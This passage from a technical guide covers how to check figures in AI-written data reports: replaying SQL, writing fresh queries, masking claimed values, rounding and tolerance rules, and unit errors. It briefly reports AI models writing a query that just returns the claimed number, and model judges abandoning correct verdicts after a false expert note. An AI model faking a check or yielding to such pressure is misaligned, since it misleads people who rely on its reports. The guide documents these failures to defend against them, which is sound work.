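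In Solatorio's example, a user asks about the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The stored value is 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The number gets a warning because the policy is "exact", although it would pass with rounding to two decimals. The rounding rule can be too loose, however, because it rounds both numbers. Rounding to whole percentages would accept a printed 6.4% for a stored 5.7%, since both become 6%. Rounding only the stored value, to the precision of the printed figure, avoids this.

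The method guarantees that a number gets the mark only if it matches the stored value its tag points to, under the declared policy. The model can't produce the mark by typing a tick, because the display software ignores ticks in the text. A stricter policy can remove marks but never add any.

That guarantee is useful only if the stored value is right, the policy suits the subject and the model chose the right tag. The last condition is the weakest, because the verifier checks only the numbers, not the words around them. With rounding to two decimals, "Thailand's economy grew by 5.69%" would get the mark if the model attached the Philippine tag. In Solatorio's own example, the model writes that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, but the stored data doesn't mark the value as a projection. The method also doesn't run the query again, so it won't detect that a figure has gone out of date.

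Coverage depends on the model too. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* acknowledges that models sometimes ignore the tagging instructions, which leaves correct numbers without a mark. This is safer than marking a wrong number, but readers may stop paying attention if most numbers have no mark. Solatorio reports that models tag numbers reasonably often after prompting or light training, but gives no rate. According to the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* documentation, the method is now an option in the bank's chatbot, Data360 Chat.

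### Figures computed outside the database

The method doesn't yet cover numbers that the model calculates from other numbers. In "Revenue was $4.82 million, up 12%", the revenue could get a mark because the database returned it, but the 12% couldn't because the model calculated it from two query results.

Replay can handle the 12% if the record includes the calculation:

```
figure:   12 percent, in "Revenue was $4.82 million, up 12%."
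inputs:   a = result of the third-quarter query   (4820000.00)
          b = result of the second-quarter query  (4300000.00)
formula:  100 * (a - b) / b
result:   12.09
```

The checker runs both queries again and applies the formula to the new results. Zhu and colleagues similarly record the formula for each computed number and where each input appears in the filings. Their agents choose the formula, but ordinary software does the arithmetic.

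Like a wrong query, a wrong formula passes replay. If the agent divides by *a* instead of *b*, "up 11%" passes every time. But the formula is short and now in the record, so a person can spot the mistake quickly.

DataSTORM's agent can run Python code on the result of a query, so the record would have to include that code. If the code uses random numbers, as many forecasting methods do, the record also needs the seed (the starting value that makes the random numbers repeatable) and the versions of any libraries. If the model did the calculation itself without running code, that step can't be repeated. Report writers can avoid much of this by doing the arithmetic in SQL, so that the query returns the 12.09 directly.

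### Reports with no recorded queries

Many reports come with no record of the queries behind their figures, and others have one for only some figures. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 66.4% of the claims in DataSTORM's reports came from the database and the rest from the internet. For OpenAI's Deep Research, which had the same data as files, 23.3% of claims came from that data. These shares include claims without figures, and a language model classified the claims by source, but they suggest that re-running queries would leave much of such a report unchecked.

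The missing queries may still be in a log. Many databases record each query with its time and account, and the agent's software may keep its own log. The checker can search these logs for queries that the report writer's account ran shortly before the report appeared. The checker should then match the query to the sentence, because a result can contain the right number by chance or, like the 256 shares, for the wrong thing.

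If the search finds nothing, the checker has to write its own query from the sentence. Lin and Tang do this for every figure in MM-ReportBench.

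## Writing a new query from the sentence

A fresh query is one the checker writes from the report's sentence, without seeing the report writer's query. It takes more work than replay, and the checker can get it wrong. But it's the only way to recompute a figure that has no recorded query, and it can expose mistakes that replay repeats. For example, if the recorded query includes cancelled orders in revenue but the finance team's definition excludes them, a checker working from the sentence and that definition would leave them out.

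The hard part is getting from words to SQL, because several queries could fit the same sentence.

### AggChecker and its candidate queries

Before large language models, a checker had to assemble candidate queries from parts and choose among them. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, AggChecker, which checks newspaper articles and other texts about a dataset.

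AggChecker first breaks the possible queries into fragments. A fragment is an aggregation such as COUNT, a column to aggregate, or a condition such as "category = gambling". AggChecker gives each fragment keywords from column names, stored values and a dictionary of synonyms. It then collects keywords from the text around the number, giving the most weight to words that are grammatically close to the number and less to words from headlines and nearby sentences. A search engine scores each fragment by comparing the two sets of keywords. AggChecker combines the fragments into candidate queries and typically runs tens of thousands of them for one newspaper article.

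In one AggChecker example, an article about suspended American football players mentions four "lifetime bans" and adds that "three were for repeated substance abuse, one was for gambling". To check the "one", AggChecker has to count the gambling suspensions that the table lists as "indef", for indefinite. Keyword matching alone won't connect "lifetime bans" with "indef".

The rest of the article also helps, since the claims in one text tend to need similar queries. Here, 11 of the 13 claims need a condition on the column "games", which holds the length of each suspension. AggChecker starts with equal probabilities and finds the most likely query for each claim. It then counts how often each function and column appears in those queries, uses the counts to set new starting probabilities, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. In this example, the probability of a condition on "games"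 rose from 0.143 to 0.417.

The second is the claimed value. Most printed figures are right, so a candidate that returns the printed figure is more likely to be the query the writer had in mind. The probability of a candidate *q* is proportional to

prior(*q*) × keyword score(*q*) × *m*(*q*)

where *m*(*q*) is *p*ₜ if the query's result rounds to the claimed value and 1 − *p*ₜ if it doesn't. The number *p*ₜ is the share of claims that the checker assumes to be true. For the "one" in the football article, the leading candidates were:

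| Candidate query | Prior | Keyword score | Result | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of indefinite suspensions for gambling | 0.057 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.197 |
| Number of suspensions for gambling | 0.137 | 0.012 | 5 | 0.059 |
| Percentage of suspensions that were for gambling | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.86 | 0.006 |

Based on the prior and the keywords alone, the second query is 3.6 times as likely as the first. But the first query returns the printed 1, which makes it 3.3 times as likely as the second. The match shifts the odds about twelvefold, which corresponds to a *p*ₜ of roughly 0.92.

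A wrong figure can pass the check if it happens to match the result of one of the many candidate queries. AggChecker therefore describes its chosen query in plain English and lets the user pick another.

Its queries are also too simple for many reports. Their conditions can only test whether a column equals a value, so AggChecker couldn't select the retailer's orders from July to September unless the table had a column for the quarter. None of its eight functions calculates growth between two periods, so it couldn't check "up 12%" either.

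### Hiding the claimed value

A language model can write both of those queries, but it may also take a shortcut. Jayasekara and Trummer (2025), in *CEDAR*, asked a model for a query to check a news article's statement about "2 fatal accidents involving Malaysia Airlines". The model wrote:

```sql
SELECT 2 AS fatal_accidents
FROM airlinesafety
WHERE airline = 'Malaysia Airlines'
  AND fatal_accidents_00_14 = 2;
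```

The 2 that this query returns comes from the sentence, not the table. If the table held a 3, the query would return nothing. Without its last line, the query would return 2 whatever the table held.

CEDAR, their checker, prevents this by masking the claimed value. It replaces the number with "x" in the sentence and in the surrounding paragraph, and asks the model for a query that finds x. With the 2 hidden, the model selected the column "fatal_accidents_00_14" for Malaysia Airlines, as it should. (Even this query only approximates the sentence. The column's name points to the years 2000 to 2014, while the article is about a single year. The numbers agree because the airline had no other fatal accidents in that period.)

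The mask should cover only the number that the query has to produce. In "Every region had at least two orders over $1,000", the $1,000 is a filter, and the model can't write the query without it. The mask can cover the "two", because the query can return the smallest number of such orders in any region and ordinary code can compare that number with two.

Some systems leave the claimed value in the sentence. *CRAFT* (2026) gives the model the whole statement and asks for the shortest query that can verify it. The queries in Lee and colleagues' Evergreen end in a true-or-false test, which has to contain the threshold. Lin and Tang instead turn each sentence into a question whose answer is the claimed value, which hides the number much as masking does.

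Knowing the expected answer could also bias the checker's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of other agents' work. The judges had tools to run code, inspect files and query databases. Each judge assessed a case, then assessed it again with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. When the judge's first verdict was right, the false note overturned it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the task. For the two Claude models, between 67% and 75% of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion.

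A printed figure is a weaker hint than an expert's verdict, so it may influence the model less. But it is easy to hide the figure from the model, along with any comments on how reliable the report is. Ordinary code can then compare the numbers, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the figure is correct.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same precaution with analyses of company filings and legal documents. One agent writes an analysis. A second agent gets the same evidence and a description of each value to find, but not the values, and works them out again. A third compares the two results and rechecks the evidence, because the first two agents could have relied on the same false premise. The comparison exposed faults in the original work in 5.9% of finance cases and 16.2% of law cases.

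### One attempt, then an agent

CEDAR begins with a single call to a language model, which Jayasekara and Trummer call one-shot translation. For the retailer's revenue, the model's instructions would contain:

```
claim:    "Revenue was x million dollars, up 12%."
type:     numeric
schema:   orders (order_id, order_date, region, customer_id, amount)
example:  another claim from this report, with its query
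context:  the rest of the paragraph, with the same x
```

Once CEDAR has a query that seems right for one claim in a document, it shows the model that claim and query as the example when prompting it to write queries for the others.

CEDAR runs the model's query and checks whether the result has the same order of magnitude as the claimed value. If it does, CEDAR rounds the result to the precision of the claim, compares the two and gives a verdict. If it doesn't, CEDAR treats the query as wrong and tries again.

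This test catches some of the checker's mistakes. A query that doesn't convert cents to dollars returns 482,000,000, which is too far from 4.82 million, so CEDAR tries again instead of wrongly flagging the figure. But the test misses a wrong query whose result is about the right size. If the model picks the second quarter by mistake, the query returns $4.30 million, and CEDAR stops trying and flags a correct figure.

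The test relies on earlier research that found wrong figures in text are usually close to the right ones. This may hold for journalists, but the wrong numbers Lin and Tang found in AI-written reports were often off by a factor of ten. If a report prints $48.2 million, an error that large makes the correct query look implausible. CEDAR still reaches the right verdict, that the claim is incorrect, but it tries all its remaining methods first, which costs more than it should.

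CEDAR also marks a claim as correct if none of its methods produces a query that runs. A figure checker should return "not enough information" instead.

When one-shot translation fails, often because the query spells a name differently from the database, CEDAR uses an agent with two tools. One tool lists the distinct values in a column. The other runs a query and returns the result with a hint about whether it is close to, greater than or smaller than the claimed value.

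Jayasekara and Trummer show how the agent checks a claim about how many glasses of wine the average American drinks in a year:

1. The agent looks up wine servings for the country "United States". The query finds no rows.
2. It lists the values in the "country" column and finds "USA".
3. It runs the query again with "USA" and gets 84, the claimed value.

The same thing could happen with the retailer if the report says "the North" and the table says "N".

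The hint is a compromise. Without it, the agent can't tell how its result compares with the claimed value, but if it saw the value itself, it could write the number into the query again. Even with only "greater" and "smaller", an agent could find the claimed value by testing one constant after another. In the wine example, the tool's message is "Value is correct", which reveals more than "close". The hint also encourages the agent to keep trying until some query matches, which makes false confirmations more likely.

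A check that needs a long exchange with the database may be less reliable. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark in which agents check claims by running SQL on large databases, found that agents generally performed worse as the exchange grew longer. Harder claims probably need longer exchanges, so this doesn't show that length itself causes the errors.

### Turning several queries into one

An agent often splits a claim into steps, so its last query depends on earlier results. For the claim "The largest region took $1.40 million", the agent's first query might find that the largest region is the North, and its second might add up the orders where the region is "North". The second query gives the right number, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the North.

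CEDAR rebuilds a single query from the steps. It runs each query in order, looks for its result among the constants in later queries, and puts the earlier query in place of the constant:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) / 100.0 AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-10-01'
  AND region = (
    SELECT region
    FROM orders
    WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
      AND order_date <  '2026-10-01'
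    GROUP BY region
    ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC
    LIMIT 1
  );
```

The inner query finds the region with the highest revenue, and the outer query adds up that region's orders. A person can now read the whole calculation in one place and rerun it.

CEDAR has to guess which constants came from earlier queries. If the agent had also run a query that returned a count of 100, CEDAR could replace the 100 that converts cents to dollars with that query. The total would then be correct only until the count changed.

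### What a sequence of attempts costs

Agents make many calls to a model, so CEDAR tries cheaper methods first. Suppose it tries the methods *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on in order. *C*(*v*ᵢ) is the expected cost of method *i*, and *A*(*v*ᵢ) is the probability that it produces the right query. The expected cost of the whole sequence is

*C*(*v*) = Σᵢ *C*(*v*ᵢ) · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − *A*(*v*ⱼ))

and the probability that at least one method succeeds is

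*A*(*v*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *A*(*v*ᵢ))

The first formula multiplies each method's cost by the probability that all the earlier methods have failed, because CEDAR runs a method only if they have. The second formula is based on the fact that the sequence fails only if every method fails.

As an illustration, suppose one-shot translation costs 1 cent and succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent costs 10 cents and succeeds 90% of the time:

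| Sequence | Expected cost (cents) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, then agent | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.0 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 97% |
| Agent, then one-shot | 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 97% |
| One-shot twice, then agent | 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 2.2 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 99.1% |

Trying the two methods in a different order changes the cost but not the probability of success. It's cheaper to start with the method that has the lower ratio of cost to success probability. That ratio is 1.4 cents for one-shot translation and 11.1 cents for the agent.

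The third sequence seems both cheaper and better only because the formulas assume that attempts are independent, so that earlier failures don't change a later attempt's chance of success. In practice, every method tends to fail on the same claims, for instance because nobody has defined a term. If one-shot translation fails on the same 30% of claims both times, the second try solves none of them, and the expected cost is 4.3 cents instead of 2.2. If the agent's failures also fall within that 30%, the sequence solves 90% of claims instead of 99.1%.

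Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. CEDAR makes the model's output more random on a second try so that it doesn't repeat the first. Among the sequences that meet the user's accuracy target, it keeps those with the largest number of different methods and then picks the cheapest.

The formulas also assume that CEDAR can detect when a method has failed, but it can only test whether the result is plausible. A wrong query with a plausible result ends the sequence before CEDAR tries a better method, so the real success rate will be lower than the calculated one.

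Estimating the costs and success rates also requires running each method on claims with known answers. Jayasekara and Trummer did this with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and CEDAR reached an F1 of 0.72 on AggChecker's claims, compared with 0.48 for AggChecker. Those models are now old, so a checker built today needs new estimates, and a single attempt may be enough for most claims.

### Thucy's division of labour

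CEDAR starts with the dataset that belongs to the text. A company's checker may first have to find the right data among many databases. Theologitis and Suciu (2026), in *Thucy*, describe a checker that knows nothing about the databases in advance and divides the work among four agents:

| Agent | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The claim | A verdict and a report with the SQL behind it |
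| Data expert | No input | A one-paragraph summary of the available databases |
| Schema expert | A question about tables or columns, and a hint about where to look | The relevant tables, columns and data types |
| SQL expert | A question about the data, and the relevant part of the schema | An answer and the SQL that produced it |

The verifier directs three experts. It requests information about the available data from the data expert and about the promising databases from the schema expert, then sends the SQL expert one question at a time. If an answer isn't enough, it requests more detail.

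The verifier reads only the experts' answers, because exploring a large database produces long lists of tables and columns, and the verifier runs on the most expensive model. The experts keep no memory between calls, so they sometimes have to find the same information twice. Their summaries may also leave something out. If the data expert's answer omits a table of returns, the verifier might never send a question about it. Theologitis and Suciu haven't measured how much each expert contributes.

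In one example, Seattle's city attorney had written that property crime and violent crime both fell in 2024. Thucy received this sentence word for word, along with a database of about 1.5 million recorded crimes. Its query counted property crimes and violent crimes in each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 40,951 | 41,220 |
| Violent crime | 5,435 | 5,477 |

Both numbers rose, so Thucy's verdict was "Inaccurate". But they rose by less than 1%, and a slightly different definition of either category could turn its rise into a fall, so readers need to see how Thucy counted.

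This is why Thucy returns its SQL. Anyone who knows SQL can see which columns and dates the query used, run it again or change a condition. Theologitis and Suciu ran this query themselves and got the same counts as the city's online dashboard. In another case, they traced a wrong verdict to the definition of "downtown". Once a person has approved a new query, the checker can also store it and rerun it for later checks.

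Thucy doesn't mask the claimed value. The SQL expert receives the verifier's question instead of the claim, so it may not receive the claimed number, but the question could still include it. Masking the number before passing the claim to the verifier would prevent this, at least for claims that contain a number.

### Choosing between replay and a fresh query

A checker should replay the recorded query for every figure that has one, because replay takes little work and rarely raises a false alarm. It should write a fresh query for every figure without a record. It should also write one for a figure with a record when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the sentence uses a term with several possible meanings, such as "revenue" or "active customer".

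Fresh queries are still needed when the records are complete. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a report writer that ties each basic claim to a value its code has computed, which gives a checker everything it needs for replay. But the report writer also describes what each value means, and replay doesn't test that description. A fresh query starts from the description, so it can expose a mismatch between the description and the value.

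Writing a fresh query for every figure would produce too many false alarms if most of the recorded queries are right. Suppose a report has 100 figures, the checker writes the right query 90% of the time, and every wrong query leads to a mismatch:

| Recorded queries that are wrong | Wrong figures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 3 | 9.7 | 24% |
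| 20 of 100 | 20 | 8 | 71% |

The first row resembles DataSTORM's audit, which found no definitely wrong query among 50. The second row is closer to reports with tricky definitions, like those in NumTrace's questions about group holdings. Fresh queries are most useful for such reports.

When the checker runs both, the combination of results helps to locate the problem:

| Replay | Fresh query | Likely explanation |
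|---|---|---|
| Matches the printed figure | Matches | The figure is right, or both queries make the same mistake |
| Matches | Differs | The queries define the figure differently, or the fresh query is wrong |
| Differs | Matches | The record belongs to another figure, or its query uses moving dates such as "the last 90 days" |
| Differs | Differs, but agrees with replay | The report misprints the figure, or the data has changed |
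| Differs | Differs from both | At least one query is wrong |

In the second row, the checker shouldn't call the figure wrong yet. It should show both queries to someone who knows the definition.

Two queries can also return the same number now but different numbers once the data changes. For example, one might keep orders dated up to and including 30 September, and the other orders dated before 1 October. These are equivalent if "order_date" holds only dates. If it also holds times, the database treats "30 September" as midnight at the start of that day, so the first query misses almost all of that day's orders. The results would still match if there were no orders that day.

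*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to test whether two queries give the same answer on every possible database. The proof can use known facts about the database, such as whether a column holds times. The paper compares two translations of the same question, but the method could also compare a recorded query with a new one. Even if the two queries are proved to agree, both could still use the wrong definition.

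The checker should write its query before seeing the recorded one, and preferably run on a different model from the report writer, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. But it should have the company's written definitions, because without them a new query for "revenue" is only another guess at what the word means.

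## Comparing the two figures: rounding, tolerance and units

The figure in a report often doesn't exactly match the result of the checker's query. For example, the report may print "up 12%" when the query returns 12.093. The checker needs a rule for how far apart the two numbers can be before it flags the claim. It also has to make sure both are in the same unit, because no such rule works when one is in cents and the other in dollars.

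### Rounding to the printed precision

Under the rounding rule, the checker rounds the recomputed value to the claimed value's precision and tests whether the two are equal. Jayasekara and Trummer use this rule in CEDAR, so a query result of 3.140 matches a printed 3.1 or 3 but not 3.143.

A printed figure is correct for a range of exact values. "$4.82 million" is correct for anything from $4.815 million to $4.825 million, and "$5 million" for anything from $4.5 million to $5.5 million. Programs differ in how they round exact halves, so the checker should accept both ends of the range.

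The checker has to read the precision from the text before it converts the text to a number, because most programs store 4.80 as 4.8. Whole numbers that end in zeros are ambiguous. "1,200 orders" could be an exact count or one rounded to the nearest hundred. If the same table lists 943 and 1,187 orders for other regions, 1,200 is probably exact.

Machine-readable company accounts avoid this guess. Companies file them in a format called XBRL, which attaches a tag to each figure, and the tag can state the precision. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022), which covers checking sums in such accounts, treats every rounded figure as a range. It also allows for truncation, which drops the extra digits, because conventions differ between countries. A report that truncates prints "$4.82 million" for anything from $4.82 million up to $4.83 million. A checker that assumes ordinary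 rounding would flag about half of that report's correct figures.

Rounding can also make a correct total differ from the sum of its printed parts. In an example from the same document, a company has €12,141,123 in debts owed to it and €45,441,321 in cash, which add up to €57,582,444. Rounded to the nearest €0.1 million, these become 12.1, 45.4 and 57.6. All three are correct, but 12.1 and 45.4 add up to 57.5. XBRL's older check raised warnings in such cases. The version that XBRL International finalised in February 2023 instead tests whether the printed figures could all have been rounded from exact amounts that add up. A checker with access to the database can avoid the problem by computing each total from the rows instead of from other printed figures.

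### Relative tolerance

The other common rule allows a fixed percentage difference. If *c* is the claimed value, *r* the recomputed value and *t* the tolerance, the claim passes when

|*c* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ *t*

With a tolerance of 1% and a recomputed value of $4.82 million, this rule accepts any printed figure from about $4.77 million to $4.87 million. That range is almost ten times as wide as the one for rounding. But the tolerance rule isn't always the more lenient of the two:

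| Printed figure | Recomputed value | Rounding rule | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.82 million | 4,820,000 | Pass | Pass |
| $4.85 million | 4,820,000 | Flag | Pass (0.6% off) |
| $5 million | 4,820,000 | Pass | Flag (3.7% off) |
| Up 12% | 12.093% | Pass | Pass (0.8% off) |
| Up 2% | 2.4% | Pass | Flag (17% off) |

A 1% tolerance won't flag a correctly rounded figure with three or more significant digits, because rounding changes it by at most about 0.5%, but it will also miss small copying errors such as $4.85 million. Correct rounding to one or two digits can change a figure by much more than 1%, so the same tolerance produces false alarms.

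The rounding rule is therefore the better default for a report that is supposed to print the figures in the database. A tolerance makes sense when two sound calculations can differ slightly, for instance because they use exchange rates from different days. Lin and Tang allow a difference of 1% in their benchmark, which is meant to score models rather than approve reports.

The rounding rule can flag trivial differences. Suppose revenue is $4,846,000 and the first draft gives $4.85 million. If a later draft rounds this to $4.9 million, the figure is wrong, because $4,846,000 rounds to $4.8 million, but few readers would care. The checker should print the size of each discrepancy so that someone can deal with the large ones first.

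### Small errors in revenue, large errors in growth

A tolerance that seems strict for revenue can be very loose for growth. The retailer's revenue rose from $4.30 million to $4.82 million, or 12.1%. A 1% error in the third-quarter figure would change it to $4.77 million or $4.87 million, and the growth to 11.0% or 13.2%.

The 1% error in revenue has changed the growth figure by about 9%. In general, if revenue goes from *b* to *a*, a percentage error in *a* is multiplied by *a* / (*a* − *b*) in the growth figure. Here that is 4.82 / 0.52, or 9.3. The factor is larger when the change in revenue is smaller. If revenue had grown by only 1%, a 1% error in the latest quarter could reduce the growth to zero or double it.

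Errors in both quarters can add up. If one quarter's revenue is 1% too high and the other's is 1% too low, the growth could come out as low as 9.9% or as high as 14.4%. So the checker should test "up 12%" as a separate claim, using unrounded inputs, even if both revenue figures have already passed.

### Values near zero

The tolerance rule divides by the recomputed value, so it is unreliable when that value is close to zero. Suppose Central's revenue grew by 0.04% and the report prints "0%". The difference is 0.04 percentage points, which is 100% of the recomputed value, so the checker flags a correctly rounded figure. If revenue didn't change at all, the formula divides by zero.

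The usual remedy is to add an absolute margin *m* and use whichever allowance is larger. The programming language Python has a standard function for this, called isclose, which tests whether

|*c* − *r*| ≤ max(*t* × max(|*c*|, |*r*|), *m*)

Its default for *m* is zero, so anyone comparing values near zero has to set a margin. Solatorio uses nearly the same formula for approximate figures but takes the percentage of the stored value alone.

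The margin has to suit the unit. A margin of 0.5 works for growth given in whole percentages. If the query returns growth as a fraction, such as 0.121, the same margin accepts anything from a 38% fall to a 62% rise. The rounding rule doesn't need a separate margin, because its allowance already depends on the last printed digit.

Signs can also cause false alarms. For "revenue fell 5%", the printed number is 5 but the query returns −5. The checker has to turn "fell" into a minus sign before it compares the two numbers.

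### "About", "more than" and percentage points

The words around a figure can change the test. For a recomputed value of $4.82 million, all of these phrases are fair:

| Wording | The claim passes if the recomputed value |
|---|---|
| "$4.8 million" | Rounds to $4.8 million |
| "about $5 million" | Is within a set margin of $5 million, such as 5% |
| "more than $4.8 million" | Is above $4.8 million, but not by more than the margin |
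| "nearly $5 million" | Is below $5 million, but not by more than the margin |

"More than $1 million" is also true of $4.82 million, but it would mislead most readers, so the third row has an upper limit. The checker should apply "more than" and "nearly" to the unrounded value. If revenue were $4,818,000, it would round to $4.82 million, but "more than $4.82 million" would be false.

The margin is a matter of judgement. Solatorio suggests that organisations that publish data could also publish the rule for checking it. For example, a drug dose might have to match exactly, while economic growth might only have to match to one decimal place.

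"Up 4%" can mean a relative rise of 4% or a rise of 4 percentage points. Suppose returning customers placed 40% of the retailer's orders in the second quarter and 44% in the third. Their share rose by 4 percentage points, or 10%. If the report prints "up 4%", the checker computes 10% and flags the claim. It should also compute the difference in points, so that it can tell the reader that "4%" was probably a mistake for "4 percentage points".

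Finance also uses the basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of how well models read company filings, has an error category for confusing percentages with basis points, and others for confusing millions with billions or one currency with another.

### When the units don't match

Unit errors usually change a figure by a recognisable factor:

| Mistake | The database holds | The report prints | Claimed value ÷ recomputed value |
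|---|---|---|---|
| Cents read as dollars | 482,000,000 cents | $482 million | 100 |
| Thousands read as millions | 4,820 thousand dollars | $4,820 million | 1,000 |
| Euros read as dollars | €920,000 | $920,000 | 0.91, if a euro is worth $1.10 |
| Fraction read as a percentage | 0.121 | 0.12% | About 0.01 |
| Total given as a rate per person | $920,000 from 8,000 customers | $920,000 per customer | 8,000 |

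Language models make such errors. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) gave a Mistral model 1,000 questions that involved different units, and the model got 301 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The model may have worked out these answers in a small unit and printed them as if they were in a larger one, though the outputs don't show the cause.

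Language can add to the problem. According to *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), models working in Japanese often wrote "760 million yen" when the answer was 7.6 billion. This may be because Japanese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands.

The checker can make the same mistakes when it writes a query. *LogicCat* (2025) found wrong unit conversions in SQL that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote to calculate energy use.

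Two figures can give the same amount in different units. LIT-RAGBench marked "500 MB" as wrong, though it equals the expected answer of 0.5 GB, because the question required an answer in gigabytes. A checker that compared 500 with 0.5 would raise a false alarm, so it should convert both values to one unit first. Solatorio's verifier does this before it applies any rule.

### What the ratio suggests

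When two values don't match, the checker can divide the claimed value by the recomputed one and see whether the ratio fits a common error. A ratio of 100 suggests that one value is in cents, and 1,000 suggests that one is in thousands. A ratio of 4 suggests a full year's figure in place of a quarter's, as with the Home Depot product lines. A small whole-number ratio can also mean that a join has repeated rows.

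Official statisticians have long used such ratios. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sends companies forms that ask for amounts in thousands of pounds, but some companies enter pounds. The ONS's *Thousand Pound Correction in Python* compares one main amount on the form with the company's figure for the previous period. In its example, a company that reported 60,000 last time now reports 50,000,000. The ratio is 833, which is between the example's limits of 350 and 1,350, so the program divides the new amount by 1,000. It then divides all the other amounts of money on the form by 1,000 without checking them.

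The limits are wide because a company's real figures change between periods. The method treats any ratio within the limits as a unit error, so it would wrongly shrink the figure of a company that really grew 400-fold, say after a merger. If the earlier figure is zero or missing, the program makes no correction.

A figure checker compares two values for the same period, so it can require a much closer match. By a rough calculation, two unrelated numbers have a ratio within 1% of a power of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on) only about 1% of the time. A ratio of almost exactly 1,000 is therefore good evidence of a scale error somewhere.

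The ratio doesn't prove where the error is. The report writer may have misread the unit, the checker's query may have converted it wrongly, or the data may be wrong. The ratio can also come from comparing a total with an average. If the retailer had 100 shops, for example, total revenue would be exactly 100 times the average per shop.

A ratio that matches an exchange rate is weaker evidence. A ratio of 1.10 could mean that the report mixed up euros and dollars, but it could also mean that one figure includes a 10% sales tax. If the checker compares each ratio with 30 exchange rates, it will find some matches by chance.

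The checker should therefore report the ratio as a hint for whoever looks into the flag, without correcting the figure. A useful message would be "The printed figure is 100 times the recomputed value. One of them may be in cents."

### Scale errors in published data

American companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both as a document for people to read and as XBRL data, and the two versions sometimes disagree. A staff notice that XBRL US (2025) reprinted describes a company whose public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) was $78 million in the document and $78 in the data.

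In early 2015, the co-founder of a company that analyses such filings told Compliance Week that scale errors were still the most common fault in them. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a float of $800 million that became $8 billion in the data. The SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) describes a ratio test. SEC staff flagged a potential scaling error if two share counts in one filing differed more than a hundredfold and the company had disclosed no reason. Some of the counts had three extra zeros.

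Suppose a report correctly gives the first company's float as $78 million, but the XBRL data in the checker's database gives it as $78. The checker flags the correct figure as an error. The only clue that the data is wrong is that the two figures differ by a factor of exactly one million.

The opposite can happen when a report copies an error from the database. In February 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in the White House, listed $8 billion in savings from cancelling one contract with the immigration agency ICE. The contract was worth at most $8 million. Tartar (2025), in *DOGE says it's saved $55 billion, itemized data show far less*, traced the error to the government's contract database, which had held the larger amount since September 2022. Correcting it cut DOGE's itemised savings from $16.6 billion to about $8.6 billion.

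Someone had already corrected the database in January. Tartar gives the date as the 28th, while MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn’t add up* (2025) quotes DOGE as saying that it was the 22nd and that DOGE had always used the right amount in its calculations. A checker that queried the database before the correction would have confirmed the $8 billion, but one that queried it afterwards would have found $8 million and a ratio of 1,000.

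A comparison with another figure could have exposed the error even then. ICE's whole annual budget was about $9 billion, and its largest contracts in the previous three years were worth about $800 million each. A checker can run similar tests on its own data, such as flagging any order larger than a region's usual monthly revenue.

### When nobody has recorded the unit

All of this assumes that the checker knows the data's unit. The retailer's schema lists "amount" as a whole number and gives no unit. The average of the three orders shown earlier is 6,149, which could mean $61.49 or $6,149. A person who knows that the retailer sells clothes would choose $61.49, but for a furniture wholesaler the larger amount might be right.

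The checker can look for evidence of the unit elsewhere, such as in a price list, a receipt for a known order or the code that displays prices on the website. If it finds none, it should return "not enough information" and give the unknown unit as the reason. Dividing by 100 because databases often store cents would only be a guess, and the report writer may have made the same one. For currencies without a smaller unit in everyday use, such as the yen, dividing by 100 would make every amount a hundred times too small.

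*MCI-SQL* (2026) points out that people who know a business can tell whether a column holds cents or dollars, and which currency, while a typical schema gives only names, types and links. Its remedy is to give the model a fuller description of each column. Many databases can store such a description next to the column itself:

```sql
COMMENT ON COLUMN orders.amount IS
  'Order value in US cents, including sales tax, before refunds';
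```

This line also settles two of the questions about what "revenue" means. It helps only if the checker reads it, so the software should include column comments in the schema it gives the model. And someone has to update the comment when the data changes.

If the retailer sells in several currencies, each row needs a currency code. Without one, SUM adds euros to dollars and returns a total with no error message. The company also has to define which exchange rate applies, such as the rate on the day of the order or the average for the quarter.

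Mixed units within one column are especially hard to diagnose. Suppose the East's system stored whole dollars while the other four regions stored cents. Dividing everything by 100 would turn the East's $920,000 into $9,200 and give a total of $3.91 million. The correct total is 1.23 times that, which isn't the size of any unit conversion. The checker would have to compare the regions one by one to find the factor of 100.

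### How CEDAR handles units and scale

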